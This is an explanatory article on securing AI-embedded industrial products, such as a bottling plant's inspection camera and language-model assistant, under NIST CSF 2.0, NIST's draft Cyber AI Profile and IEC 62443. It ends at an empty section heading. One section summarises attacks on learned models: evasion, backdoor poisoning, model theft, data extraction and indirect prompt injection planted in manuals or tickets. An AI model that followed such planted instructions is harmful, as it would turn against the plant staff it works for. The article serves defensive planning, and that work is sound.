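# Cybersecurity of AI-embedded industrial products under NIST CSF 2.0 and IEC 62443

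## AI-embedded industrial products and the two frameworks

An AI-embedded industrial product is a device or program for a factory, utility or similar plant that relies on a machine-learned model for some of its behaviour. The buyer may not know that the model is there. Companies usually organise the security of such products under the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF 2.0), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems. Both cover ordinary security work, such as passwords, updates and network design, at length. How far they cover attacks on the model is harder to say because it depends on the product and the wording of particular requirements.

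### Four learned products in one plant

A soft-drink bottling plant that treats its own water might use AI in four ways. A camera above the filling line photographs every bottle, a neural network inside the camera classifies each one as sound or chipped, and an air jet knocks those classified as chipped off the belt. A maintenance program uses months of vibration and temperature readings from the compressors to estimate which machine will fail soon. In the water treatment room, an anomaly detector compares flows, tank levels and valve positions with patterns from normal operation and raises an alarm when they diverge. The engineers use an assistant built on a large language model (a model trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language) to explain alarms, search manuals and draft code for the controllers.

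These products work in or next to operational technology (OT), the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment and processes. *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts of OT. A programmable logic controller (PLC) repeatedly reads inputs, runs its control logic and updates its outputs, with each cycle taking milliseconds. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from many controllers and lets staff supervise them from one place. Operators view the process and give commands through a human-machine interface, and a historian archives the time-stamped readings.

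OT security differs from office security in several ways. A control loop that pauses for a security update can spoil product or become unsafe, so availability usually comes before confidentiality. Controllers often stay in service for 15 to 25 years, well after their makers stop supporting them. Encryption and attack detection have to run within the controller's cycle time. An attack can also break machinery or injure people. Vardhan and colleagues cite Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in 2010, and Triton, which reached the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. They also point out that common industrial protocols such as Modbus have no built-in authentication, so anyone who can alter traffic on such a network can alter the readings a learned anomaly detector receives.

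Engineers use the Purdue model to classify equipment by level, from 0 at the physical process to 5 at the corporate network. The levels below follow *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies. The right-hand column shows where the bottling plant's products fit.

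| Purdue level | Typical equipment | In the bottling plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | The camera's image sensor and the air jet |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | The neural network in the camera, which triggers the jet |
| 2, local supervisory | SCADA, operator screens | The anomaly detector |
| 3, site-wide supervisory | Historians, production management systems | The maintenance program |
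| 4 and 5, enterprise and business networks | Business IT | The language-model assistant |

The agencies describe the same general pattern, with predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. Two of the placements are debatable. The camera is a sensor, but it also makes a control decision on its own, as a controller does. The assistant runs on the business network, but if an engineer gives it a connection that can load code onto a PLC, its output reaches level 1, so the level where a product runs is a poor guide to how far its errors can spread.

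### CSF 2.0: outcomes for an organisation

NIST (2024) published CSF 2.0 in February 2024 as a voluntary framework for organisations of any size or sector. Earlier versions were titled *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*, and the new name reflects a wider audience. The central part, the Core, lists outcomes that a well-run organisation would want to achieve. NIST sorts them into six functions, which it divides into 22 categories and then into subcategories, each with a code. SaltyCloud's vendor guide, *NIST CSF 2.0*, counts 106 subcategories.

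The examples in the last column are illustrations from the bottling plant and do not come from NIST.

| Function | Categories | What an outcome might look like in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6: organisational context; risk strategy; roles; policy; oversight; supply chain | A named manager answers for the assistant and for the contract with its supplier |
| Identify | 3: assets; risk assessment; improvement | The inventory lists the neural network as well as the camera |
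| Protect | 5: identity and access; training; data security; platform security; resilience | Only two engineers can replace the maintenance model |
| Detect | 2: continuous monitoring; adverse event analysis | Staff notice that the camera has stopped rejecting bottles |
| Respond | 4: incident management; analysis; reporting; mitigation | Workers inspect bottles by hand while engineers investigate |
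| Recover | 2: carrying out the recovery plan; communication | The plant reloads a trusted copy of the model |

Subcategories are short and general. ID.AM-02 concerns inventories of software, and GV.OC-05 concerns whether the organisation understands and communicates the outcomes, capabilities and services it depends on. A bottler that rents its maintenance program from a cloud service could fairly read GV.OC-05 as covering that dependence, but the text does not mention models and would not prompt a reader to consider them. NIST says the CSF's outcomes are "not a checklist of actions to perform" and leaves the choice of actions to each organisation. Online supplements provide implementation examples, which are sample actions, and informative references, which map subcategories to passages in outside standards and regulations.

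NIST writes that the functions, categories and subcategories of CSF 2.0 apply to all information and communications technology an organisation uses, including OT, and to AI systems. None of the 22 categories is specific to AI. NIST refers readers to its separate AI Risk Management Framework for the wider risks of AI.

An organisation applies the Core through profiles. A Current Profile records which outcomes it achieves now and to what extent, and a Target Profile records which ones it has chosen to aim for. The bottler might first limit the profile to the filling line, then collect its policies, inventories and risk records, and write both profiles. It would then compare them to find gaps, make a prioritised action plan from those gaps, carry it out and update the profile, repeating the process as often as needed. A group of organisations with a common concern can also start from a Community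 Profile, a published baseline for a sector, technology or type of threat. One example is NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which ranks the subcategories by their importance for AI.

Tiers describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages its cybersecurity risk. The four tiers range from Partial (Tier 1), where a company reacts case by case, through Risk Informed and Repeatable, to Adaptive (Tier 4), where it adjusts continuously as risks change. Because the tiers rate management practices rather than individual products, a Tier 4 company can still own a camera with very weak security.

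CSF 2.0 as a whole addresses organisations and certifies nothing, so a camera cannot pass or fail it. It affects products indirectly, when a buyer uses it to decide what to require. NIST suggests that an organisation can use a Target Profile to express its security requirements to suppliers. Governments can also make the framework compulsory for particular bodies. In either case, somebody has to turn "the organisation understands its software" into a requirement that a camera maker can meet, and for learned models most of the difficulty is in that step.

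### IEC 62443: requirements for plants, systems and components

IEC 62443 is much more specific to industrial equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops it with the International Society of Automation (ISA), and the two bodies publish the same technical content. According to ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide from an ISA industry alliance, the committee first considered using ordinary IT standards but found them insufficient because an attack on a control system can kill people, harm the environment or ruin the product. The series covers "industrial automation and control systems", a term that includes the people and policies that run a process as well as the hardware and software.

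The planned series has fourteen documents in four groups, which the part numbers show.

- General parts (62443-1-x) set out terms, concepts and models.
- Policy and procedure parts (62443-2-x) cover the plant operator's security programme, patching, and the duties of service providers.
- System parts (62443-3-x) cover risk assessment (3-2) and the technical requirements for a whole control system (3-3).
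- Component parts (62443-4-x) cover how a manufacturer develops its products (4-1) and what a single product must be capable of (4-2).

By June 2025, eight of the fourteen had been published as joint ISA/IEC documents. ISAGCA dates the system requirements to 2013, the development requirements to 2018 and the component requirements to 2019. The committees therefore settled all the main technical requirements before the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and it is unlikely that anyone drafted these parts with a language-model assistant in mind. An older requirement can still be suitable, since a rule about who may change a file works as well for a model file as for any other.

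*The Structure and Contents of the ISA/IEC 62443 Series*, documentation from the chip manufacturer Microchip, names three roles. The asset owner, here the bottler, runs the plant. The system integrator assembles and configures the components and installs them on site. The product supplier makes a component, such as the camera. ISAGCA lists four roles because it separates firms that integrate a system from firms that maintain it.

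AI-embedded products blur this division of labour. If the camera arrives with a general model and the bottler's staff retrain it on photographs of their own bottles, the asset owner has done some of the product supplier's work, probably without the supplier's development process. If the camera maker started from a model trained by another company, that company also shaped the product's behaviour, and the bottler may never have heard of it.

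The technical requirements all descend from seven foundational requirements (FRs), which the IEC lists in its own summary of the series:

1. Identification and authentication control: establishing who or what is connecting.
2. Use control: limiting what an identified user or program may do.
3. System integrity: preventing unauthorised changes.
4. Data confidentiality: keeping information from people who should not have it.
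5. Restricted data flow: limiting which parts of the system can communicate.
6. Timely response to events: recording and reporting security events so that someone can act.
7. Resource availability: keeping the system working, including under attack.

Part 3-3 turns these into system requirements, from which Part 4-2 derives component requirements (CRs) for individual products. Some requirements have enhancements that apply only at higher security levels.

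Before applying any of this, the asset owner divides the plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with common security needs, and a conduit is a controlled communication path between zones. Under Part 3-2, the owner identifies the system under study, makes a first estimate of the risk and draws the zones and conduits. If the estimated risk exceeds what the owner will tolerate, a detailed assessment follows. The owner then documents and approves the resulting requirements. Part 3-2 requires or recommends separating business equipment from control equipment, and separating out safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices that connect through external networks. In the bottling plant, the filling line and the water treatment room might be two zones. If the maintenance program sends its readings to the supplier's cloud, it probably belongs in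 its own zone.

Each zone and conduit gets a security level (SL), which describes the attacker it should withstand:

| Level | Attacker to resist |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violation |
| SL 2 | Intentional attack by simple means, with low resources, generic skills and low motivation |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control systems, moderate motivation |
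| SL 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, skills specific to industrial control systems, high motivation |

The scale measures skill by knowledge of industrial control. A person who can compute an image that defeats a neural network may know nothing about PLCs, so it isn't obvious where that person belongs on the scale.

The same four grades are used in three ways, and confusing them makes it easy to misread a sales brochure. The target level (SL-T) is the level a zone needs, according to the risk assessment. The capability level (SL-C) is the level a product can provide when it is properly integrated and configured. The achieved level (SL-A) is the level the finished installation provides. According to Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*, the asset owner sets the target, buys components with suitable capabilities, has the system built, and then checks that the achieved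 level is at least as high as the target. A camera sold as "SL 3 capable" can sit in a zone that achieves only SL 1, for example because nobody changed the default password.

A full level is a list of seven numbers, one for each foundational requirement. The IEC gives the example (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3) for a zone where confidentiality and event response matter little and most other requirements matter a lot. Suppose the filling line has this target and the camera's capability is (3, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 3). The camera falls short only in the third number, system integrity, by one level. The bottler can buy another camera or add a compensating countermeasure, which is protection from outside the product. A gateway that verifies every file on its way to the camera might be enough. After commissioning, each of the seven achieved numbers has to equal or exceed its target, because a surplus in one does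 not offset a shortfall in another.

Compensating countermeasures exist largely because plants keep running old equipment that cannot support newer security features. They may also matter for learned models, for which the most practical protection is often outside the model itself.

Part 3-3 also requires that security measures not harm the essential functions of a high-availability system unless a risk assessment supports the measures. Essential functions include the safety functions, the control function and the operator's ability to view and manipulate the equipment. Anyone who protects the camera by blocking suspicious images therefore has to work out what the production line does when the filter makes a mistake.

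Unlike CSF 2.0, IEC 62443 supports certification. ISASecure, a programme of the ISA Security Compliance Institute, certifies components against Part 4-2, systems against Part 3-3 and manufacturers' development processes against Part 4-1. The IEC's conformity-assessment scheme, IECEE, also issues certificates for these parts. For processes, the series uses maturity levels from 1 to 4 instead of security levels. Like the CSF tiers, these levels grade how consistently people follow a procedure.

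### What changes when behaviour is learned

ISAGCA also defines a security level as a measure of confidence that a system is free from vulnerabilities and functions in the intended manner. For conventional software, the intended manner is usually written down. An older inspection camera might contain the rule "reject the bottle if the dark area at the neck exceeds 40 pixels". An engineer can read that rule, question the threshold, and test the camera at 39, 40 and 41 pixels.

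The neural network contains weights instead of such a rule. These are a large set of numbers that a training program adjusted until the outputs matched the labels on a collection of photographs. The network's behaviour depends on those weights, and therefore on the photographs and labels. Someone who relabels enough photographs before training changes the product's behaviour without editing its program. An integrity check on the finished software would not detect this, because the file on the camera is the one the manufacturer released.

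A specification also cannot cover every input. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The manufacturer can write "the camera shall reject chipped bottles", but nobody has a definition of "chipped" in terms of pixels. The labelled photographs serve as the definition, and the product relies on the network to generalise sensibly from them to other images. The network usually does, but an attacker searches for images where it doesn't.

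Flaws in a neural network are also repaired differently from flaws in conventional code. A manufacturer can fix a flaw in the code that reads a camera's network messages by correcting some lines and shipping a patch. If the camera uses a neural network that accepts chipped bottles under a certain glare, there may be no line to correct. The manufacturer can collect more photographs and retrain the network, but retraining can shift many weights at once, and the new model may do worse on bottles that the old one handled well. The bottler then has to retest the camera on everything, which is more work than installing a patch in plants where every change needs a maintenance window. This is one reason the development practices in IEC 62443-4-1 need some interpretation before they can be applied to a model.

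Models can also go wrong without an attacker. CISA and ASD's ACSC list both drift, in which a model loses accuracy because current data no longer resemble its training data, and a lack of explainability, which makes errors hard to diagnose. If the bottler changes its glass supplier, the camera may start to reject good bottles. Together, these problems can help hide an attack, since staff who see accuracy decline slowly will probably suspect the glass first.

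Conventional security still matters. The camera has firmware, a network port and an administrator's password, and under the same guidance, access control, auditing and encryption apply to AI systems too. An attacker who can log in as administrator has little need for subtler attacks. The learned part adds risks that a one-time inspection does not remove. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal systems, to AI. NIST presents the result as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. That model fits the CSF's cycle of profiles better than it fits a certificate for one version of a component.

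### Five attacks on the learned part

NIST maintains a taxonomy of attacks on learned models, a field called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It separates predictive AI, which covers the camera, the maintenance program and the anomaly detector, from generative AI, which covers the assistant. Vassilev, Hamin et al. (2026) released a draft of the next edition under the same title on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST's bulletin (NIST, 2026), the draft focuses on agentic systems, which take actions as well as give answers, and adds an index of attacks on them.

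The bulletin uses the term "SI systems" because Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in new non-statutory documents, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The abbreviation may confuse readers of IEC 62443, where "SI" already stands for system integrity and sometimes for system integrator.

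Five classes of attack matter most for the bottling plant. The codes come from the index of the 2025 edition.

- Evasion (NISTAML.022) means changing a model's input at run time so that it gives a wrong output. NIST illustrates it with stray road markings that mislead a driverless car, and the bottling plant's equivalent would be a mark or a patch of light that makes a chipped bottle pass as sound.
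- Poisoning means changing the training data or the training process so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The damage can be general, or it can be confined to chosen inputs, as in backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), where the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.
- Model theft, which the index calls model extraction (NISTAML.031), means obtaining a model's inner details or a working imitation of it, for instance by sending it many inputs and recording the answers. The manufacturer loses a trade secret, and the thief gains a copy on which to rehearse evasion unobserved.
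- Data extraction (NISTAML.038) means getting a model to reveal confidential information from its training data or from other data it can reach. The index uses this name for generative models and lists related attacks on predictive ones, such as membership inference (NISTAML.033), which tests whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Prompt injection (NISTAML.018) means placing instructions in text that a language model reads so that it follows them instead of its user. In the indirect form (NISTAML.015) the attacker never talks to the assistant and leaves the instructions in something it will read later, such as a manual or a maintenance ticket.

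These attacks need different kinds of access. An attacker may be able to evade the camera without network access, by altering the bottle or the lighting. Poisoning the maintenance program requires access to the historian, or to the supplier's training data months before delivery. Indirect prompt injection can require only sending the plant a document. Zones and conduits restrict some of these routes well, but they do not stop an altered bottle that arrives on the conveyor or a malicious manual that arrives through a conduit the owner approved.

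Such attacks are possible, but it is less clear how often they happen in practice. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, still ranks prompt injection as the most serious threat to language-model applications, although there have been few known incidents. Apostol Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, said in Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) that attacks exceeded the available mitigations in both number and power. Operators who install an AI-embedded product therefore can't count on buying a fix for each of the five, and have to decide what the production line should do when the model is wrong.

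## NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile for CSF 2.0

CSF 2.0 covers AI systems in principle, but none of its 106 subcategories mentions a model, so a bottler working through them has to guess where its AI models matter. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* is an attempt to remove this guesswork for everyone. In it, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) rate each subcategory's importance for AI and add advice wherever they think AI calls for something different.

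The project began with a concept paper in February 2025. At a workshop that April and in three working sessions in late summer, people from the AI and security communities told NIST that they wanted guidance built on the CSF, which many of them already used. According to NIST, more than 6,500 people joined the group that advised on the profile. NIST released a preliminary draft, which precedes the initial public draft, on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST warns that the text may change significantly.

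The draft profile is written for readers who already run a cybersecurity programme. It adds to that programme rather than replacing it, which is why much of it refers the reader back to ordinary practice.

### Three focus areas and no definition of AI

The profile consists of six long tables, one for each CSF function. Each row contains a subcategory, some general remarks and three columns, which Megas and colleagues call focus areas:

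- Secure is about protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, together with their data, suppliers and infrastructure.
- Defend is about using AI for cyber defence, for example to sort through thousands of alerts.
- Thwart is about withstanding attackers who use AI themselves, for example to write convincing phishing emails.

The bottling plant's camera, maintenance program and assistant belong under Secure. The anomaly detector belongs under both Secure and Defend, because it is a machine-learning system that needs protection and it also finds attacks. The Defend column describes a risk that the plant would miss if it used only the Secure column. If a detector keeps learning from daily activity, an attacker can set off its alarm repeatedly while the network runs normally, and the model may come to treat the pattern as a false alarm and stop reporting it. The Cyber AI Profile suggests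 preventing such a detector from training during operation, or validating the data it trains on.

Every cell also carries a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). According to the draft, the ratings are subjective and don't reflect difficulty, and "foundational" does not mean low priority. The six subcategories with priority 1 in all three columns concern vulnerabilities, threats, the likelihood and impact of attacks, general staff training, logging, and finding the root cause of an incident.

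Megas and colleagues chose not to define AI so that the profile would remain useful as the field changes. They leave the term open to its broadest sense, and their examples include language models, anomaly detection and neural networks, as well as search engines, expert systems and hand-written heuristic rules. The older inspection camera, with its rule about 40 dark pixels, might therefore count as AI. A PLC arguably also fits the definition that a footnote repeats from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which refers to machine-based systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments.

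The breadth does little harm in a company's internal programme, where including too much just adds some paperwork. It is a bigger problem in a purchase, because a supplier asked "does this product contain AI?" can pick whichever meaning suits the sale. The bottler would do better to ask whether any of the product's behaviour depends on parameters fitted to data. A neural network always meets that test, and a rule an engineer wrote by hand usually doesn't.

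### What the Secure column asks for

In 57 of the 106 cells in its Secure column, the draft Cyber AI Profile states that standard cybersecurity practices apply. Of these, 48 contain no other advice and nine add a reason. One more cell, on monitoring outside service providers (DE.CM-06), makes the same point in different words. The remaining 48 cells contain advice specific to AI.

| Function | Subcategories | AI-specific advice | Standard practice only | Priority 1 |
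|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 13 | 18 | 6 |
| Identify | 21 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Protect | 22 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| Detect | 11 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Respond | 13 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Recover | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 106 | 48 | 58 | 23 |

Much of this is reasonable. A plant authenticates people who log in to a camera the same way whether or not the camera contains a neural network, so adding AI terms to the cell would not help.

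The priorities are easier to misread because, in effect, they mostly measure how much AI changes a task rather than how much the task matters. The advice for 47 of the 50 subcategories with priority 3 is only standard practice, while 20 of the 23 with priority 1 have advice specific to AI. Authentication (PR.AA-03) has priority 3, yet a camera that still has its factory password is easier to attack than a neural network. The draft says that all subcategories deserve consideration, but also that an organisation may choose to address only the priority 1 subcategories first. A plant that did so would be relying heavily on the security programme it is supposed to have already.

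The twelve subcategories below come from all six functions and matter most for the plant's products.

| Subcategory | Priority | Advice in the Secure column |
|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-05, services the organisation depends on | 1 | Identify outcomes that rely on AI and tell the relevant teams; make sure users can recognise mistakes and know what to do about them |
| GV.SC-06, checks before signing with a supplier | 2 | Consider how trustworthy the supplier is, how open it is about its data, and how it trains and evaluates models |
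| ID.AM-02, software inventory | 2 | "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", although embedded AI may be hard to identify |
| ID.AM-03, maps of network traffic | 1 | Separate the traffic of people, ordinary programs, AI tools and outside parties; track traffic around sources of models and datasets |
| ID.AM-07, data inventory | 1 | Record where datasets came from and how they changed during training, since modified data could indicate poisoning |
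| ID.RA-01, vulnerabilities | 1 | Identify, track and record new classes of vulnerability, such as adversarial input |
| PR.DS-11, backups | 2 | Keep protected, tested copies of validated models, clean training data and configuration files |
| PR.PS-04, logs | 1 | Log additional parameters, such as detection thresholds |
| DE.CM-02, monitoring the physical environment | 3 | Standard practice |
| DE.CM-09, monitoring hardware and software | 1 | Track what AI systems do; consider monitoring inputs and outputs for attacks or odd behaviour |
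| RS.AN-03, root cause of an incident | 1 | Expect to need new expertise, tools and methods for attacks such as adversarial input |
| RC.RP-03, integrity of backups | 2 | Consider whether the data caused the incident, and change or add data if so |

For GV.OC-05, the profile is a clear improvement on the bare CSF, because it asks directly which outcomes rely on AI.

The advice under ID.AM-03 suits an office better than a plant. Its examples of AI traffic come from tools that search the web or use an organisation's resources. A camera that signals an air jet over a wire produces no such traffic, and its status messages look like those of any other device. The second half of the advice is more useful for a plant, because the plant can monitor the connection that delivers new models to the camera.

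DE.CM-02, which covers monitoring of the physical environment, is the weakest entry for an industrial reader. For an office computer, that environment means locked doors and perhaps a camera in the server room. The bottling camera's model takes its input from the physical environment, so someone could change that input by altering a bottle or the lighting, and standard monitoring of doors and badges would record nothing unusual.

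The column covers the five attacks on learned models unevenly. Adversarial input, the profile's usual term for evasion, appears under risk assessment, training, monitoring, incident analysis and resilience. Poisoning appears under risk, data inventories and backups. Data extraction appears as "data leakage". PR.DS-10 illustrates it by comparing a database that returns exactly what a query specifies with a service that retrieves information by meaning, where it is harder to control what gets out. Prompt injection appears by name only once in the column, under ID.RA-02, which recommends academic publications as a source of news about it. Theft of the model does not appear by name in any row of the profile.

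Some advice that a plant needs appears only in the Defend column, though it belongs in the Secure column too. For checking restored systems (RC.RP-05), the Secure column lists only standard practice, while the Defend column recommends testing restored models for leftover poisoning and confirming that they perform as expected. Poisoned data can affect the bottler's camera as well as a security tool, so there is no obvious reason to test only the security tool. Similarly, for supplier contracts (GV.SC-05), only the Defend column recommends that buyers require vendors to disclose the scope of the model and its data. Readers should therefore check both columns, even for products that have nothing to do with defence.

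The draft gives little advice under Respond and Recover partly because guidance on AI incidents is still being developed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 2026 meeting where more than 400 participants discussed gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to AI incidents. It lists future work, including updating NIST's general incident response guidelines, collecting evidence, and clarifying the responsibilities of those who develop, deploy and use a model. If the bottler's camera starts to pass chipped bottles, for example, it may be unclear whether the plant or the manufacturer should investigate the neural network.

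### The embedded-AI inventory problem

A company can't protect a model it doesn't know it has. A software inventory typically lists products, versions and suppliers. The bottling camera would appear in it as a camera with a certain firmware version, with no mention of the neural network that decides which bottles to reject. The network may even have been added after purchase, since a routine update could replace the 40-pixel rule with a neural network and change only the version number in the inventory.

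In the row for ID.AM-02, Megas and colleagues write that AI capabilities are increasingly embedded in existing systems, and that identifying such systems "may not always be straightforward", especially when a third party is involved in the purchase. They nevertheless say that standard practice applies.

This is defensible because the process of keeping an inventory is the same for AI as for anything else: somebody asks what is in the product, records it and updates the entry. But standard practice also produced the entry that says only "camera". The plant needs a list of the new things to ask about, and the Defend column in the same row provides one. It recommends including models, agents, data, programming interfaces and access keys, along with their connections and permissions. The draft Cyber AI Profile also suggests an AI software bill of materials, a parts list that would name the model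 and its components. The profile is voluntary, so it does not oblige suppliers to provide such a list.

ID.AM-02's priority of 2 is also questionable. A plant that began with the 23 priority 1 subcategories would skip it, and would then record vulnerabilities under ID.RA-01 and data sources under ID.AM-07 only for the models it already knew about. For an industrial buyer, ID.AM-02 should probably come first.

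### A camera with an undisclosed model

Suppose the bottler bought the camera from a brochure that advertised "smart inspection" but had no description of how it works. The quality manager now uses the Cyber AI Profile to write a Current Profile and a Target Profile for the filling line. She works mainly from the Secure column and draws on the Defend column where it helps. The entries below are illustrations.

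| Subcategory | Current Profile | Target Profile | Question for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-02 | The inventory lists the camera and its firmware | It also lists any model, with its version and maker | Does any of the camera's behaviour depend on parameters fitted to data? |
| GV.OC-05 | Staff know that the camera rejects chipped bottles | Staff know when it tends to fail and how to inspect without it | Which bottles and lighting conditions cause mistakes? |
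| GV.SC-06 | The plant checked the price and the warranty | The plant reviews training and evaluation before it buys | How did you test the model, and on what? |
| ID.AM-07 | No record of training data | A record of its source and version | Who took and labelled the photographs? |
| ID.RA-01 | The plant tracks firmware flaws | It also tracks attacks on the model | Has anyone tested altered bottles or lighting? |
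| ID.RA-07, managing changes | The plant approves firmware updates | It retests the camera when the model changes | Will you tell us when an update changes the model? |
| PR.DS-11 | A copy of the firmware | A tested copy of the approved model and its settings | Can we restore an earlier model separately? |
| RS.AN-03 | A technician checks the lens and the wiring | Someone can examine images and scores from the time of the fault | What does the camera log, and for how long? |

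The plant can close some of the gaps between the two profiles on its own, for instance by training staff to inspect bottles by hand. Closing most of them depends on the supplier. The first question matters most because a false or evasive answer makes the others pointless. If the supplier refuses to answer, the quality manager can still write "unknown, treat as learned" in the inventory and plan accordingly. This is a sensible default, but it does not come from the profile.

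Megas and colleagues want buyers to make sure that a supplier's training methods and input data are accessible and transparent, but the supplier may also have good reasons to be cautious about disclosing them. A camera maker may regard its training photographs as its most valuable asset, and details about its model can make the model easier to steal. A large drinks company can negotiate access under a confidentiality agreement, while a small bottler buying one camera may get only marketing material.

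ID.RA-07 has the most direct effect on costs. The draft Cyber AI Profile states that even small changes to an AI system may introduce unknowable risks, and that it can be impossible to predict the effect of a change without making it and testing the result. The plant needs to keep a collection of chipped and intact bottles for this retesting.

### How much robustness is enough

Even if the supplier answers every question, the quality manager still has to decide whether the camera is good enough, and the profile contains no threshold for making that decision.

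Under ID.IM-01, the draft Cyber AI Profile recommends choosing metrics that match the organisation's goals and warns that accuracy often fails to show whether performance is adequate. For example, if the filling line fills 36,000 bottles an hour and one in 2,000 is chipped, 18 chipped bottles reach the camera every hour. A broken camera that never rejected anything would miss all 18 but still classify 99.95% of the bottles correctly.

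Two other measures are more informative. Precision is the share of rejected bottles that really are chipped, and recall is the share of chipped bottles that the camera rejects. A common summary of the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Camera A has a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.80. Camera B has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.99. Both have an F1 score of about 0.885, but A misses 3.6 chipped bottles an hour, while B misses 0.18, or about one every five and a half hours. B also throws away four or five sound bottles an hour. A bottler worried about broken glass in drinks would readily choose B, but the F1 score would not show the difference. Megas and colleagues make the same point about F1 for an organisation that cares more about false alarms.

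These figures come from ordinary bottles, and a recall of 0.99 in normal production is weak evidence of recall under attack. To write a usable requirement, the quality manager would have to specify what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows about the model, and how well the camera must still perform. She might demand a recall of at least 0.95 on bottles carrying any mark smaller than one square centimetre, against an attacker who owns an identical camera. The profile gives no guidance on making these choices and no procedure for testing the camera against them. For further help, it refers readers to sources such as NIST's taxonomy of attacks and ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's knowledge base of attacks against AI.

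The profile sets no figure partly because the CSF focuses on outcomes, and a figure that suits soft drinks could be far too lax for vials of medicine. For an encryption outcome, the buyer can supply the missing detail by naming an established algorithm and key length, but the profile has no equivalent for the robustness of a neural network. Two plants could therefore both report meeting ID.RA-01 even if one ran a thorough test and the other only listed "adversarial input" in a spreadsheet.

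Restoring a backup may not solve the problem either. The draft Cyber AI Profile notes under PR.IR-03 that earlier versions of a model can share its weakness, and that building and deploying a resistant one may be difficult. If a patch of light defeats version 5 of the camera's neural network, it may defeat version 4 too. The profile also calls for guardrails and backup plans in its general remarks on GV.OC-05. At this plant, the most dependable backup plan is probably to have a person inspect the bottles.

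### Criticism, revision and companion documents

NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) describes discussions of governance problems, AI attack surfaces, the profile's stability over time and the need for a consistent taxonomy of AI. It also records suggestions for more specific, risk-based guidance and for resources such as use cases. The need for a taxonomy does not fit well with the decision not to define AI. The interest in use cases is understandable, since the quality manager had to invent most of the entries in her table.

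NIST followed up with three online working sessions on 28 April, 5 May and 12 May 2026. The first dealt with updating the profile's elements and contents, the second with extending its technical content and the third with usability. These topics suggest that NIST took the requests for detail and practical help seriously. NIST had planned to release the initial public draft in 2026, but in mid-November 2026 the project page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no such draft. A buyer citing the profile in a contract should therefore give the date of the December 2025 version, because the priorities may change even if the subcategory codes stay the same.

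The worry about stability has already proved justified. Many rows cite the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, and NIST has since drafted a new edition under a different publication number. NIST also postponed adding the AI Risk Management Framework to the profile's references. Version 1.0, published in 2023, is a general guide to the responsible use of AI, of which security is only one part, and it was under revision, as the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for comment. The draft keeps the four headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Until NIST finishes it, any mapping between the framework and the profile will be provisional.

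A companion project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), may provide more concrete requirements. It builds on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which is much more specific than the CSF. An overlay adapts controls from the catalogue to a particular situation. Megas and colleagues list overlays for generative AI, for predictive AI that an organisation uses or fine-tunes, and for AI agents working alone or together. The predictive overlay would suit the camera, the maintenance program and the anomaly detector. The assistant would fall under generative AI, and also under agents if it can load code onto a PLC.

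Overlays could fix some of the profile's vagueness. For example, the profile cites control CM-08 beside ID.AM-02. CM-08 calls for an inventory of system components, and an overlay could specify that an AI system's components include the model file and the version of its training data, both of which the bottler's inventory lacks. NIST was still developing the overlays in December 2025 and gave an update on them at the January workshop.

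Neither project is specifically about plants. The profile mentions power grids that use AI to balance loads, but its Secure column has no advice on operational technology, and it excludes considerations beyond cybersecurity. That leaves out most of what a plant engineer would ask about physical safety, such as whether the line should stop or keep running when the camera becomes unreliable. In April 2026, NIST issued a concept note for an AI risk profile for critical infrastructure, where such questions would fit better.

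## A camera with a neural network under IEC 62443-4-2

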